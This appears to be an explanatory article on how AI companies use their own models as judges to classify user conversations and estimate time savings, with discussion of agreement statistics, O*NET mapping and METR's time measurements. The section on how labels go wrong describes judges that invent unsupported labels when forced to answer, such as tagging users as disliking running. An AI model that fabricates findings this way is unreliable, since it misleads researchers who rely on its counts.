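# Can AI systems reliably measure their own economic and behavioral impact?

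## How a model is used to measure its own use

In self-measurement, an AI company uses its own language model to measure how people use its models, and with what effect. A model prompted to act as a judge reads transcripts, the stored text of conversations or coding sessions between users and a model. It answers questions about each transcript, such as what kind of work the user was doing or how long a person would have needed for it without AI. Software then adds up the answers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described its system in December 2024, and OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have since published comparable studies of ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini. The results inform claims about which occupations use AI, how much time it saves and what it may do for national productivity.

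### Why companies do it

In *Clio*, the paper that introduced Anthropic's tool, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) give four reasons why a company has trouble learning from its users' conversations. Users confide personal and business matters to chatbots, so letting staff read the conversations raises a privacy problem. The reading is also repetitive and sometimes distressing. Users send millions of messages a day, far more than any team could read. Finally, a company that released its usage data might show competitors who its customers are. A model gets around the first three difficulties cheaply. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of a run over 100,000 conversations at $48.81, about a twentieth of a cent each. At OpenAI, the study *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, likewise used an automated pipeline on a representative sample of ChatGPT use. According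 to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, no researcher on the study read users' messages.

A transcript preserves a user's request in detail that few people would bother to write down in a survey, which collects memories and opinions. It can also show how big a task was. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) points out that a count of report-writing tasks treats a five-minute report and a five-day report alike. A model that reads the transcript may be able to tell them apart.

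Transcripts don't show what happens outside the chat, so for its June report on Claude's economic effects, Anthropic (2026) added a survey and linked the answers of about 9,700 users to samples of their sessions. Respondents thought AI could do a larger share of their work than Anthropic's usage-based measure for their occupations implied, though people who answer a Claude survey probably use AI more than their colleagues do.

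### From transcripts to totals

Anthropic's tool, formerly called Clio, is now called Anthropic Insights. A run begins with a random sample of conversations from one product over a set period. For each of a set of studies in spring 2026, Anthropic drew about 250,000 conversations from individual accounts, excluding business customers. The choice of period affects the results. Anthropic's earlier economic reports each used seven days of data, while the June 2026 report used a continuous daily sample. In that sample, tax conversations were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. The share of personal conversations rose from around 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends.

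Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives the plainest account of the next step. A researcher writes a fixed set of questions, called facets, and Claude answers them for every conversation. A typical open-ended facet is "What task is the user working on?" Other facets call for a number or a choice from a list. A few don't need a model, since ordinary code can count the messages in a chat, for example.

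*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) prints the full text of a prompt that sorts messages into work and non-work. The model must answer 1 or 0 and gets one example of each. "Rewrite this HR complaint" is work, and "does ice reduce pimples?" is not. Any published share of "work use" from such a classifier depends on the wording of the question and on those two examples. If a nurse typed the second question while on shift, it would probably be classified as non-work unless earlier messages revealed the context.

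Software tallies the numeric and multiple-choice answers. For open-ended answers, a program first converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm called k-means then groups similar embeddings into clusters. Claude reads examples from each cluster, writes a title and a short description for it, and arranges the clusters under broader headings. Each conversation goes into exactly one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations span several topics.

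Before anyone sees the output, the system drops clusters with too few accounts or too few conversations, which deliberately excludes rare uses. In a further pass, a model removes descriptions that contain private details. The output is a list of the remaining descriptions with a count beside each. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a poorly phrased question can put conversations into categories that misrepresent them, and that such errors are hard to catch because no one can read the underlying conversations.

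### One case: eleven minutes for a curriculum

The best-known use of this method is Anthropic's November 2025 estimate of time savings. Anthropic had Claude match 100,000 Claude.ai conversations to tasks in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations and their tasks, such as developing a curriculum.

For each conversation, Claude answered two further prompts, each with a few sentences of reasoning and then a number. For the first, it estimated how many hours "a competent professional" would need to do the work without AI, assuming that this person already had the skills, the tools and all the background information. For the second, it estimated how many minutes the user had spent on the task with the model. Anthropic took the median of each set of answers for each O*NET task, so the published figures describe a typical conversation about that task. For curriculum development, the median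 estimates were 4.5 hours without AI and 11 minutes with it.

The rest is arithmetic. Time savings are one minus aided time divided by unaided time:

1 − 11/270 ≈ 0.96, or 96%.

The speedup factor is the same comparison turned over, 270/11, or about 25.

The model estimated both times, and the 96% and the 25 are calculated from them, so an error in either time affects those figures too. Nobody timed the users who, in Anthropic's summary, complete such tasks "in just 11 minutes". Following its prompt, the judge estimates the minutes from the number and complexity of the user's messages and from "realistic typing/reading speeds". Anthropic also gives the task an implied labor cost of $115, which does use one figure from outside the model, the average hourly wage of teachers in government statistics.

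Errors in the time estimates affect the two summary figures differently. If a professional really needs 2.25 hours, half of Claude's estimate, time savings fall only from 96% to 92%, but the speedup factor falls from about 25 to about 12. If the 4.5-hour estimate is right but the user spent another 49 minutes fixing the draft in a word processor, aided time rises to an hour, time savings fall to 78%, and the speedup factor falls to 4.5. The prompt allows the judge to include relevant work done outside the chat, but the judge must estimate that time without seeing it, and Anthropic lists this among the study's main limits.

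### What the other companies have done

Time estimates are the most ambitious product of self-measurement, but most published work only sorts conversations into kinds of work. The companies' methods for doing this look similar in outline. *Where can AI be used?* (Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues, 2026) compares the approaches of Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The table below follows that comparison, with the larger sample from Anthropic's first paper on the subject, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), and also includes Google's later study, *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026).

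| Company | Judge | Conversations | Task list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude | About 1 million; over 4 million in the first paper | O*NET tasks |
| Microsoft | GPT-4o | About 200,000 | O*NET intermediate work activities |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 mini | About 1 million | O*NET intermediate work activities, reported in broader groups |
| Google | Gemini | About 14.7 million interactions | O*NET tasks |

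Microsoft's entry is not strictly self-measurement, since GPT-4o is OpenAI's model, though Copilot ran on OpenAI's technology. The OpenAI entry may also name the wrong model. David Deming, a co-author of the ChatGPT study, wrote in the newsletter forklightning that the team used "gpt-5", without the "mini". A smaller model may well label differently from a larger one.

The biggest difference is not obvious from the last column. *Working with AI*, Microsoft's study (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), counts about 19,000 tasks at the bottom of the O*NET hierarchy, each belonging to a particular occupation. Above them are about 2,000 detailed work activities, then 332 intermediate ones, then 41 general ones, all of which cut across occupations. Tomlinson and colleagues preferred activities because a judge can assign them without tying a conversation to a particular occupation, as it must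 with tasks. They also counted a conversation toward every activity it matched, on average about three for what the user wanted and six for what the AI did. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), which later applied nearly the same procedure to Microsoft's workplace product, reported averages of only 1.68 and 3.26. Anthropic's "share of conversations" and Microsoft's "share of activity" are therefore different quantities, even where the labels sound the same.

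Iscenko and colleagues write that their data record interactions, and that a completed conversation does not guarantee that the user reached a goal, saved time or produced anything of economic value.

### Reliability, validity and the numbers that express them

A judge can lack reliability or validity, two concepts from measurement theory. Reliability is whether repeated measurements of the same thing give the same result. Validity is whether a measurement captures what its makers say it captures. A judge that always returned 4.5 hours for the curriculum task would be perfectly reliable, but its estimate would not be valid if teachers actually needed two hours.

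For quantities such as hours, researchers usually report a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. Rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) compares only the order of the tasks, measuring how well their ranking by the judge's estimates matches their ranking by true times. Identical order gives 1, no relation gives 0, and reversed order gives −1. The other common choice is an ordinary correlation computed on the logarithms of the times, because task times run from minutes to days and a few very long tasks would dominate a correlation computed in plain hours. On a log scale, equal ratios count equally, so the step from 6 to 12 minutes is as large as the step from 5 to 10 hours.

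Both correlations can be perfect even when the estimates are the wrong size. Suppose three tasks take 1, 4 and 16 hours, and a judge estimates 2, 4 and 8. The order is right and the points fall on a straight line on logarithmic scales, so both correlations equal 1, although the judge doubled the shortest time and halved the longest. It also matters whether a correlation is evidence of reliability or of validity, as Anthropic's tests show. When Anthropic reworded the unaided-time prompt, the log correlation between the versions was 0.89 to 0.93, which is evidence of reliability. The evidence of validity was much weaker, with a rank correlation of 0.44 between Claude's estimates and the tracked times of real software tasks.

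Labels need a different statistic. The natural one is the percentage of items on which two coders agree, and it can mislead badly when one label is common. Imagine two people who each sort the same 200 conversations into "work" and "other". Each of them says "work" 180 times, or 90% of the time. They agree on 170 conversations, which is 85% and sounds respectable. But two people who handed out labels at random in those proportions would both say "work" on 81% of conversations and both say "other" on 1%, and so would agree 82% of the time without reading a word. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room the coders actually fill:

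κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.17.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The low value in this example reflects a real problem, because the two coders each put 20 conversations under "other" but have only 5 of them in common. Anyone studying the non-work conversations would get quite different collections depending on whose labels they used.

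Tomlinson and colleagues compared their model judge with human labels on 195 conversations. Raw agreement was well over 90%, because nearly all of the 332 activities are absent from any given chat and absences are easy to agree on. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was about 0.40. Two humans reached only about 0.51 with each other, which Tomlinson and colleagues attribute to blurry boundaries between the activities. Kappa can also vary widely within a study. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan that shares its title with OpenAI's paper, reports 0.82 for whether a conversation served work, coursework or personal ends, and 0.55 for the user's intent.

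Agreement among models deserves less trust than agreement between models and people. Cai and colleagues had seven people and three versions of a GPT-5.1 pipeline classify 30 AI applications by the work they do. The pipelines agreed with the people about as well as the people agreed with one another, which is encouraging. The pipelines agreed with each other significantly more, but that is expected because they were built on the same model, and any shared mistake would have raised their agreement.

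Three questions apply to every figure a judge produces: whether the answer is stable, whether it is right, and who chose the question. The last is easy to overlook because correlation and kappa don't measure it. In the curriculum case, Anthropic asked how long a competent professional would need. It could have asked how long that user would have needed, or whether the user would have written a curriculum at all without Claude, and each question would have led to a different saving from the same transcripts. Anthropic concedes that the analyses AI companies publish "often answer the lab's questions", and in 2026 it let three outside research groups ask their own.

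## Labelling what conversations are about

Sorting conversations by subject is the simplest job a judge does, and many other figures depend on it. For example, Anthropic's time-saving figures for curriculum development are based on the conversations Claude matched to that task. If Claude had also included conversations about students' revision timetables, the medians of 4.5 hours and 11 minutes would cover both kinds of work.

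### Choices before the first label

A researcher can give the judge a fixed list of labels or let groups form from open-ended answers. OpenAI's researchers used a fixed list of 24 topics. As forklightning explains, the topics don't overlap and together cover every message. Fixed labels keep the same definitions from month to month, so they are useful for counting, but the list includes only topics its makers thought of. Tamkin and colleagues built Anthropic's tool around open-ended groups to find uses nobody had thought to ask about, such as interpreting dreams or having Claude run a tabletop role-playing game. The broad headings above such groups can be nearly meaningless. In a demonstration on public chats, a question about what is "epistemologically real but not metaphysically real" and a request for help with an overloaded graphics processor were both grouped under "Explain concepts and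 solve problems across diverse fields".

The measured share of each activity also depends on how many labels a conversation can receive. OpenAI's judge assigned each message to one work activity, while Microsoft's could assign any number to a conversation. To calculate shares, Tomlinson and colleagues divide each conversation equally among its activities, so a chat with three activities adds a third to each. The equal split is a convention, and it ignores how much of the chat each activity takes up. If nine-tenths of a chat concerns a budget and the rest a cover letter, each activity still gets half.

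Results can also depend on whether the judge labels messages or whole conversations. Conversations are hard to label because some people use one long chat for many subjects, while a single message often lacks context, so OpenAI's team compromised. According to forklightning, the judge labelled single messages but could see the ten messages before each one. OpenAI's finding that 73% of ChatGPT use is unrelated to work is therefore a share of messages, and the share of conversations could be quite different. If someone has nine one-message chats about personal matters and one work chat of 21 messages, work accounts for 10% of the conversations but 70% of the messages.

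Sampling can introduce the same difference without anyone noticing. Tamkin and colleagues drew some samples by picking Claude's replies at random and keeping one per conversation, which makes longer conversations more likely to be selected. They drew other samples by picking conversations directly. They used the first method to compare languages and the second to list the most common uses of Claude.ai.

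A judge may also see the user's other conversations. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to label 686,722 Copilot conversations from 2024 as schooling, paid work, household tasks, personal care, leisure or unclear. The model first read all of a user's sampled conversations and wrote a short profile. A second prompt then gave it the profile to use in labelling each conversation. This substantially improved accuracy on the conversations used for development. Their human coders also found that reading several of a user's chats often clarified what one of them was for. OpenAI gave its judge no information about the user, though forklightning concedes that it would probably have helped.

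User profiles may bias the judge's labels in a way that the accuracy figures don't show. Daepp and Slaughter report that 58% of the people who ever used the chatbot for schooling did so in most of their conversations. A judge that has just read "this user is a student" may label doubtful conversations as schooling and so inflate that number. Human coders who have read the same user's chats could have the same bias, and then comparing the judge with them wouldn't expose the error.

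### Mapping conversations to O*NET

O*NET's list of work activities is linked to employment and wage statistics, so researchers can use it to connect chats to occupations. A list of 332 activities is too long for one prompt, so Tomlinson and colleagues labelled conversations in steps. GPT-4o first summarized the user's goal and the AI's action in the style of an O*NET activity, with four rewordings of each. The researchers then used embeddings to rank all 332 activities by similarity to those summaries. GPT-4o worked down the ranking, answering yes or no for each activity, in batches of twenty because larger batches made its labels worse.

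The user's goals and the AI's actions need separate labels because they often differ. If someone asks for help with a faulty computer, the user's activity is "Resolve computer problems" and the AI's is "Advise others on the design or use of technologies". In 40% of the Copilot conversations Microsoft studied, the two sets of labels had nothing in common. A statement about what people use Copilot for can therefore be based on either of two quite different sets of labels.

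The mapping loses a good deal of information. Cai and colleagues point out that O*NET's basic tasks are compound, so it is hard to tell which part of a task is relevant. A chat that produces one quiz might match an invented task such as "prepare lesson plans, teach classes and mark tests", and the whole task would then count as one that people do with AI. Partly for this reason, Cai and colleagues broke O*NET's tasks into nearly 16,000 single activities. Tomlinson and colleagues add that O*NET describes American jobs, can lag behind current practice, and leaves out unpaid work such as housework and volunteering. A parent's chat about meals for a sick child may be labelled with an activity that O*NET associates with dietitians. The database also leaves out the work of connecting one task to the next, which is part of what an employer pays for.

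Very broad activities cause the opposite problem. When OpenAI's team compared labels with users' occupations, "Making Decisions and Solving Problems" ranked in the top two for every occupation with enough data. It came first in sales, ahead of selling, which forklightning calls "extremely surprising". People in different jobs may use ChatGPT in similar ways, or the activity may be so loosely defined that almost any request for advice fits it.

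Even perfect labels would not settle how many jobs AI affects. Tomlinson and colleagues estimated the share of workers who have at least half of their tasks, weighted by importance, represented in Copilot use. That share is roughly 0% if an activity must make up 1% of chat activity to count as represented, and roughly 100% if 0.01% is enough. They conclude that usage data can support comparisons between occupations but not an overall count of affected workers.

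### How labels go wrong

A judge that is required to answer a question will do so even when the conversation contains no relevant evidence. In its guidance for outside researchers, Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a question about each user's attitude toward running. Someone who asks for book recommendations might be labelled "dislikes running", on the grounds that readers prefer to sit still. The output would then include a count of users who dislike running, with no sign that the label was made up. The risk is greatest when the question assumes a fault, as in "what did the assistant do wrong?", because the judge will then report one for every conversation. A related problem is that judges can label behavior too harshly.

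People also struggle when they must choose a label and none fits. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, had to mark chats from WildChat, a large public collection, as completed, partially completed or not completed. Many chats contained no task. For example, a user typed "Hi", the model asked how it could help, and the chat ended. None of the three labels was correct for these chats. One coder tended to mark them as completed and the other didn't, which accounted for most of their disagreement.

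Small differences in wording move conversations between categories. Daepp and Slaughter's prompt counts unpaid projects, such as personal websites and game development, as work if they improve the user's earning potential. A teenager building a game for fun could therefore count as working, though the same chat would be leisure if the prompt counted only paid work. Their definition of schooling includes "formal or structured questions" of the kind that might appear on an assignment, so an adult who writes formally out of habit could count as a student.

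Wording can also make two companies appear to disagree. Anthropic reported a rise in "directive" conversations, in which users hand over a whole task. OpenAI found that "Doing" messages, which ask for a finished output, fell as a share of the total. As forklightning notes, the companies used different classification prompts. More importantly, Anthropic classified only conversations it could match to job tasks, while OpenAI classified everything. Both trends could be real, and neither is strong evidence for or against the other.

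Software can also split one activity across several open-ended groups, because Claude may describe the activity in different ways and the clustering step separates descriptions that differ enough. Tamkin and colleagues saw this when they ran their tool on artificial conversations whose subjects they already knew. It divided most of the chats about books between a group on literary works and a group on "complex global issues in politics, culture, and society", so the size of the literary group understated how many chats were about books. The tool also put unlike subjects together, placing many questions about geopolitics in "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". Anthropic's privacy rules add to this mixing, because the company merges some groups that are too small to publish.

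Anthropic warns that the groups also vary between runs on the same data, because both the model's wording and the clustering involve chance. If "debugging Python" holds 3% of conversations in one run and 2% in the next, users' behavior may not have changed. Because the group sizes are unreliable, it is hard to test whether they are valid.

About 10% of Claude.ai conversations span several topics, but each is counted under only one. If a user fixes a spreadsheet and then asks for a birthday poem, one of the two requests will probably be missing from the totals. Some requests are more likely to be dropped than others. When Tamkin and colleagues checked Claude's summaries of 200 conversations, the main fault was that summaries of long chats left out some requests. These summaries tended to keep the more harmful requests. Subjects that people usually raise in passing will therefore look rarer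 than they are.

Some conversations never get a label. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), which analyzed about 135,000 conversations, GPT-4o failed on chats longer than its input limit and returned some other answers in an unusable format. Newer models accept far longer inputs, but any limit excludes the longest conversations first.

### Testing a question on the wrong conversations

Privacy rules make it difficult to catch these faults by reading some conversations and comparing them with the labels. Anthropic (2026) says that its own teams instead revise a question many times over several weeks. The three outside groups in its 2026 pilot couldn't do this because every round of results would have needed a new privacy review. They tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the chats, and then ran them on Claude conversations. Some questions that had worked well on WildChat produced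 misleading categories on the Claude data.

Anthropic's explanation is that WildChat leans toward casual and creative use. WildChat's researchers had gathered the chats by offering free access to OpenAI's models, and Tamkin and colleagues found that a large share were requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney. On Claude.ai, web and mobile app development alone made up more than 10% of conversations. If a researcher asks, "What is the user creating?", the answer on WildChat is often clear, such as an image prompt or a story. But a Claude.ai user who is checking a lease or looking for a bug isn't creating anything, and the judge has to name a creation anyway. The WildChat test would have contained too few such cases to reveal the problem.

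Once the question runs on private data, researchers see only group descriptions and counts. In the Oxford study, Anthropic's staff removed all the results from one question because they "strongly suspected" that a misphrased prompt had made the descriptions misleading. They were reviewing the descriptions, so the problem must have been visible there. A misphrased question that produced believable groups would probably have passed their review.

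OpenAI's accuracy checks have this limitation too. OpenAI compared the judge's labels with human judgments on WildChat messages, so the agreement figures apply to ChatGPT only if its messages are about as hard for the judge to label as WildChat's.

### How accurate the labels are

In the original validation of Anthropic's tool, Tamkin and colleagues checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to 183 groups, 100 built from ordinary Claude.ai conversations and 83 from conversations that safety systems had flagged. On average, 3% of the conversations in a group didn't clearly belong there, which is the figure Anthropic's users are most likely to see. The errors were often mild, such as a stock analysis in a group about business case studies.

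That is a good result for a narrow test. The reviewers checked whether each conversation fitted its group, not whether it fitted another equally well, so a topic split across three groups would pass with no errors. The reviewers also saw the tool's answer before giving their own, and Tamkin and colleagues don't report how often two reviewers agreed. Anthropic now warns that the 3% applies only to questions about topic. The original paper didn't validate groups based on Claude's behavior or users' emotional states.

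A second test used 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages, written by Claude on 20 subjects. The tool put 94% under the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing, and more than 92% in every language. These conversations were probably easier to sort than real ones, because each had a single assigned subject. Tamkin and colleagues had also supplied the 20 headings, so the 94% is evidence that the tool can sort conversations into a fixed list. The literature and geopolitics muddles arose when it had to create its own headings.

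In other studies, people labelled conversations themselves, and researchers then computed kappa. A judge's kappa needs to be compared with the kappa between people, because a judge can't agree closely with two coders who disagree with each other. In the published checks on subjects and activities, people disagree a lot. According to a review of OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* on the blog Thoughtful Technologist, the human check covered 149 WildChat conversations, and the kappa between coders on topics was 0.46. For O*NET activities, Tomlinson and colleagues cite a kappa of 0.27 between two people in the same OpenAI study.

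Microsoft's coders did better on a similar task. Three of the paper's authors labelled the conversations, and the team used 95 of them to tune its prompts and kept 100 for the final test. On those 100, kappa ranged from 0.41 to 0.58 between pairs of people, and from 0.34 to 0.53 between the judge and each person. But the test was somewhat easier than the real task. For each conversation, the coders chose from 20 activities, all drawn from the 100 that the system had ranked as most similar. If the right activity ranked below those 100, the coders couldn't pick it, and the miss didn't count against the system.

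Daepp and Slaughter ran the largest of these checks, on 756 conversations from 58 users in 51 countries. They coded the conversations themselves, without seeing the judge's labels. Their kappa with each other was 0.61, and the judge's kappa was 0.66 with one of them and 0.55 with the other. Daepp and Slaughter stress the 0.66 and conclude that the judge is at least as reliable as a second human coder. The average of the judge's two kappas suggests that it is about as reliable, which is still a respectable result. They also report a kappa of 0.74 between the judge and the human consensus, but that covers only the 70% or so of conversations on which both coders agreed, which are presumably the easier ones.

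*The StudyChat Dataset* (2025) labels students' requests to ChatGPT during an AI course by type, using both broad and specific categories. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) classifies single messages to a model as collaborative or directive, with three people labelling a sample of 100.

| Study | What the labels describe | Kappa between people | Kappa between judge and people |
|---|---|---|---|
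| Daepp and Slaughter | Area of life, six options | 0.61 | 0.55 and 0.66 |
| *The StudyChat Dataset* | Kind of student request, broad | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| *The StudyChat Dataset* | Kind of student request, specific | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Tomlinson and colleagues | O*NET activities, 332 options | 0.41 to 0.58 | 0.34 to 0.53 |
| *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* | Collaborative or directive message | 0.51 | 0.20 to 0.40 |

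For areas of life and broad kinds of request, the judges come close to human agreement. They fall a little short on the finer categories, and well short on whether a message is collaborative. That question has only two answers, but having few options evidently doesn't help when the distinction is a matter of interpretation. *Bowling with ChatGPT* shows a similar gap in percentage agreement. Averaged over topics and several more subjective labels, its human coders agreed with each other 83.8% of the time, and GPT-4o matched the final human label 76.8% of the time.

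Agreement figures are inflated when they come from the sample that researchers used to develop their labels, partly because the coders have learned each other's habits. In *The StudyChat Dataset*, agreement among the same four people fell from a kappa of 0.74 on broad labels to 0.58 when they labelled new material without further discussion. For Daepp and Slaughter's coders, it fell from 0.85 to 0.61.

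The best score is still 0.82, from the four-country *How People Use ChatGPT*, for labelling conversations as work, coursework or personal use. These categories are fairly distinct, which helps. But a single author supplied all the human labels, and the study dropped ambiguous cases, leaving 194 conversations. Both choices would tend to raise the score.

### What to count, and how

Judges assign conversations to broad, clearly defined categories about as consistently as people do, so shares and trends in those categories are usable. These categories include work, coursework and personal use, as well as areas of life if the report gives the definitions. Labels for individual O*NET activities are less reliable, with a kappa around 0.4, so it is safer to combine the activities into larger families and compare their ranks than to quote a percentage for one activity. Reports shouldn't quote the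 sizes of open-ended groups as measurements.

Even a good label can give a poor estimate of a subject's share when the subject is rare. If 1% of conversations are about a subject, and a judge recognizes 90% of them but wrongly applies the label to 2% of the others, the measured share will be almost 3%, and about two-thirds of the labelled conversations will be mistakes. The same kind of error matters less for common subjects. If a judge recognizes 90% of work conversations and mislabels 10% of the rest as work, a true rise from 30% to 40% will appear as a rise from 34% to 42%, which overstates both levels and understates the rise but shows the correct direction.

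This holds only while the error rates stay the same. A new prompt, a different judge or a change in who uses the product can shift them between reports. Error rates that differ between countries can also distort comparisons. Daepp and Slaughter found that schooling makes up a larger share of AI use in poorer countries, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between that share and national income per person. If people there more often write in a formal second language, the "formal or structured questions" rule could create part of that pattern. Separate kappas for each country could show whether it does, but a single kappa for all countries can't. The four-country study does report accuracy by country, from 84% in Nigeria to 94% in India, but with about 50 conversations from each, chance could explain the gap.

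Forced answers are the easiest problem to fix. Anthropic advises giving the judge an explicit "nothing notable" or "n/a" option, or first using a separate classifier to pick out the relevant conversations. The option needs limits, or the judge may use it for every hard case. Daepp and Slaughter's prompt reserves "unclear" for messages that are uninterpretable or could belong to any category, such as "hello", and the label accounted for a small share of use.

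When open-ended groups are unstable, Anthropic recommends using fixed categories for the counts and the open-ended groups to describe what each category contains. For example, a researcher might report the share of conversations about legal questions and use the groups to show that these include tenancy disputes and employment contracts, without giving a percentage for either. When conversations often cover several subjects, allowing more than one label per conversation avoids recording only one of them.

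Researchers can easily measure the effect of wording by putting two reasonable versions of a question to the same conversations and publishing both shares. If "work" comes out at 30% under one definition and 38% under the other, readers learn more from that range than from either figure alone. A check on real traffic is harder but possible, at least inside Anthropic. In the original validation of Anthropic's tool, reviewers read 200 Claude.ai conversations alongside Claude's summaries and found 93% of the summaries accurate for ordinary conversations. The same kind of check on a new question would catch errors that a trial on WildChat can miss.

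## Estimating how long the work would take a person

Every time-saving figure depends on estimates of aided time, which the user spent on the task with AI, and unaided time, which the task would have taken without it. A company could record at least part of the aided time. Nobody did the work unaided, so a researcher can check that estimate only against people who did similar work.

### What the prompts ask for

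Under Anthropic's unaided-time prompt, the judge estimates how long a competent professional would need "to complete the tasks done by the Assistant". The estimate is therefore based on what Claude produced, which may be more than the user needed. If a user wants three dates for a timeline and Claude writes a four-page history, the estimate covers all four pages. The judge also assumes that the professional already has all the relevant background, so the days a new employee spends learning a project don't count. Anthropic notes that these choices could bias the result either way. The estimate leaves out the effort of hiring someone and explaining the job, but Claude's work may also be worse than a professional's.

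Other researchers have worded the question differently. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 mini to estimate the size of requests to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An agent is a model that can act on its own, for example by editing files and running programs. In February 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, published a study of its own staff's sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

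| Study | Imagined worker | Work the judge times | Source of aided time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Competent professional with all relevant context | Tasks the assistant did | Judge's estimate |
| Johnston and colleagues | Experienced human | The user's request, hands-on work only | None; the estimate is of task size |
| METR | Experienced software engineer with full context | Successful output only | Times of typed messages |

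METR used the strictest definition. Its prompt tells the judge not to count failed or abandoned requests, setting up the agent, explaining code that the agent wrote in the same session, or fixing trivial bugs that the agent introduced. If an agent builds a feature, breaks something else and repairs it, METR's judge should count only the feature, but a judge with Anthropic's prompt could reasonably count the repair too, since the assistant did it. The same transcript can therefore have several defensible unaided times even if the judge makes no mistakes.

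### Guessing or counting the aided time

Anthropic's judge estimates aided time from the text of the conversation alone. Two users can leave identical transcripts even if one spent twenty minutes checking a contract clause and the other pasted it into an email without checking it.

METR instead divided each person's day into ten-minute windows and added up the windows that contained at least one message typed by the user. If the windows start on the hour, messages at 9:02 and 9:08 count as ten minutes, and messages at 9:08 and 9:12 count as twenty. A developer who reads the agent's code from 9:20 to 9:50 without sending a message adds nothing to the total. The count can therefore be too high or too low, but anyone with the message times can reproduce it, and it doesn't depend on a model's estimate.

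Counting by person also helps when someone runs several agents at once. METR counts each time window only once, however many sessions are active in it, and divides the total time the day's work would have taken unaided by the total active time. Timing single tasks is much harder in this situation. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that their measurements of time per task were unreliable for developers who used several agents at once.

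Window counting can go wrong when one agent starts another and writes its instructions, because the transcript may then show a "user" message that no person typed. METR checked 100 "user" messages from its most advanced user and found no obvious mistakes.

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) provides some evidence on how well models infer elapsed time from a transcript, although it concerns their own running time. It asked three agents how long they had taken on 23 finished tasks. When the session contained clues such as timestamps in logs, GPT-5.6 Sol was typically off by a factor of 1.07. Without the clues, it was typically off by a factor of 5.4, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 by about 2.6. Much of this error came from short quiz questions. On the other tasks, the three agents were off by factors of 1.4 to 2.0.

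Older models also estimated their own running time poorly. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, found that GPT-4o claimed to have taken 42 seconds on responses that took 8. GPT-5, asked in advance, overestimated its time by a median factor of about 6. Garikaparthi also asked models which of two tasks would take them longer, using 26 pairs chosen so that obvious clues didn't help. They were right 46% to 58% of the time, which is close to chance. Garikaparthi attributes these results to models having read a great deal about how long tasks take people, but being unable to observe their own speed or the passage of time. Newer agents still tend to overestimate. In *AgentTime*, 63% to 83% of forecasts, depending on the agent, exceeded the actual running time.

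These results don't imply that models misjudge how long people take. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko varied the question in an early trial, Fable 5 estimated that a skilled professional would need about four times as long as it would, so it distinguishes between the two. The results matter more for aided time, which the judge also has to infer from a transcript. Anthropic's prompt lists six things to consider, but message times aren't among them. Supplying those times, with a rule for long gaps, would remove much of the guesswork, though it wouldn't show what the user did after closing the chat.

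### A competent professional has no single time

Checking the unaided estimates requires human times for comparison. The cheapest source is a forecast, such as a developer's estimate before starting a job. Some software teams also log the hours they spend on each ticket (a written request for a fix or feature). The most expensive source is paying people to do a task and timing them.

METR has paid professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, for more than 800 timed attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets each task's time at the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For three people who took 1, 2 and 8 hours, that is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 8, or about 2.5 hours. The ordinary average would be 3.7 hours, because the 8-hour attempt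 raises it more.

METR calculates how long a task takes a person using only successful attempts, so the time of someone who gave up after six hours is not counted. On the longer tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. For 21 tasks, METR had no timed attempts to use and relied on researchers' estimates.

A reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, measured how much such choices matter. METR uses the human times to calculate a model's "time horizon", which is how long a task takes a person when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. Taking the failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. An error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. But the rate at which horizons grow from model to model changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

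Familiarity with the work can matter even more. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that its human times are probably longer than experts would need in their everyday jobs, because the contractors came to each task with little context. On a small set of fixes to METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. At that ratio, a fix that takes a maintainer 20 minutes would take a contractor 1 hour 40 minutes to 6 hours. If a user completes it with AI in 10 minutes, the speedup factor is 2 compared with the maintainer and 10 to 36 compared with the contractor.

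Both comparisons are legitimate, but they suit different decisions. A company deciding whether its own engineers should use an agent needs the maintainer's time, while a company that would otherwise hire a freelancer needs the contractor's. Anthropic's prompt specifies a professional who has all the background, which seems closer to the maintainer. But a judge who reads only the conversation has little evidence of how much that background would shorten the job.

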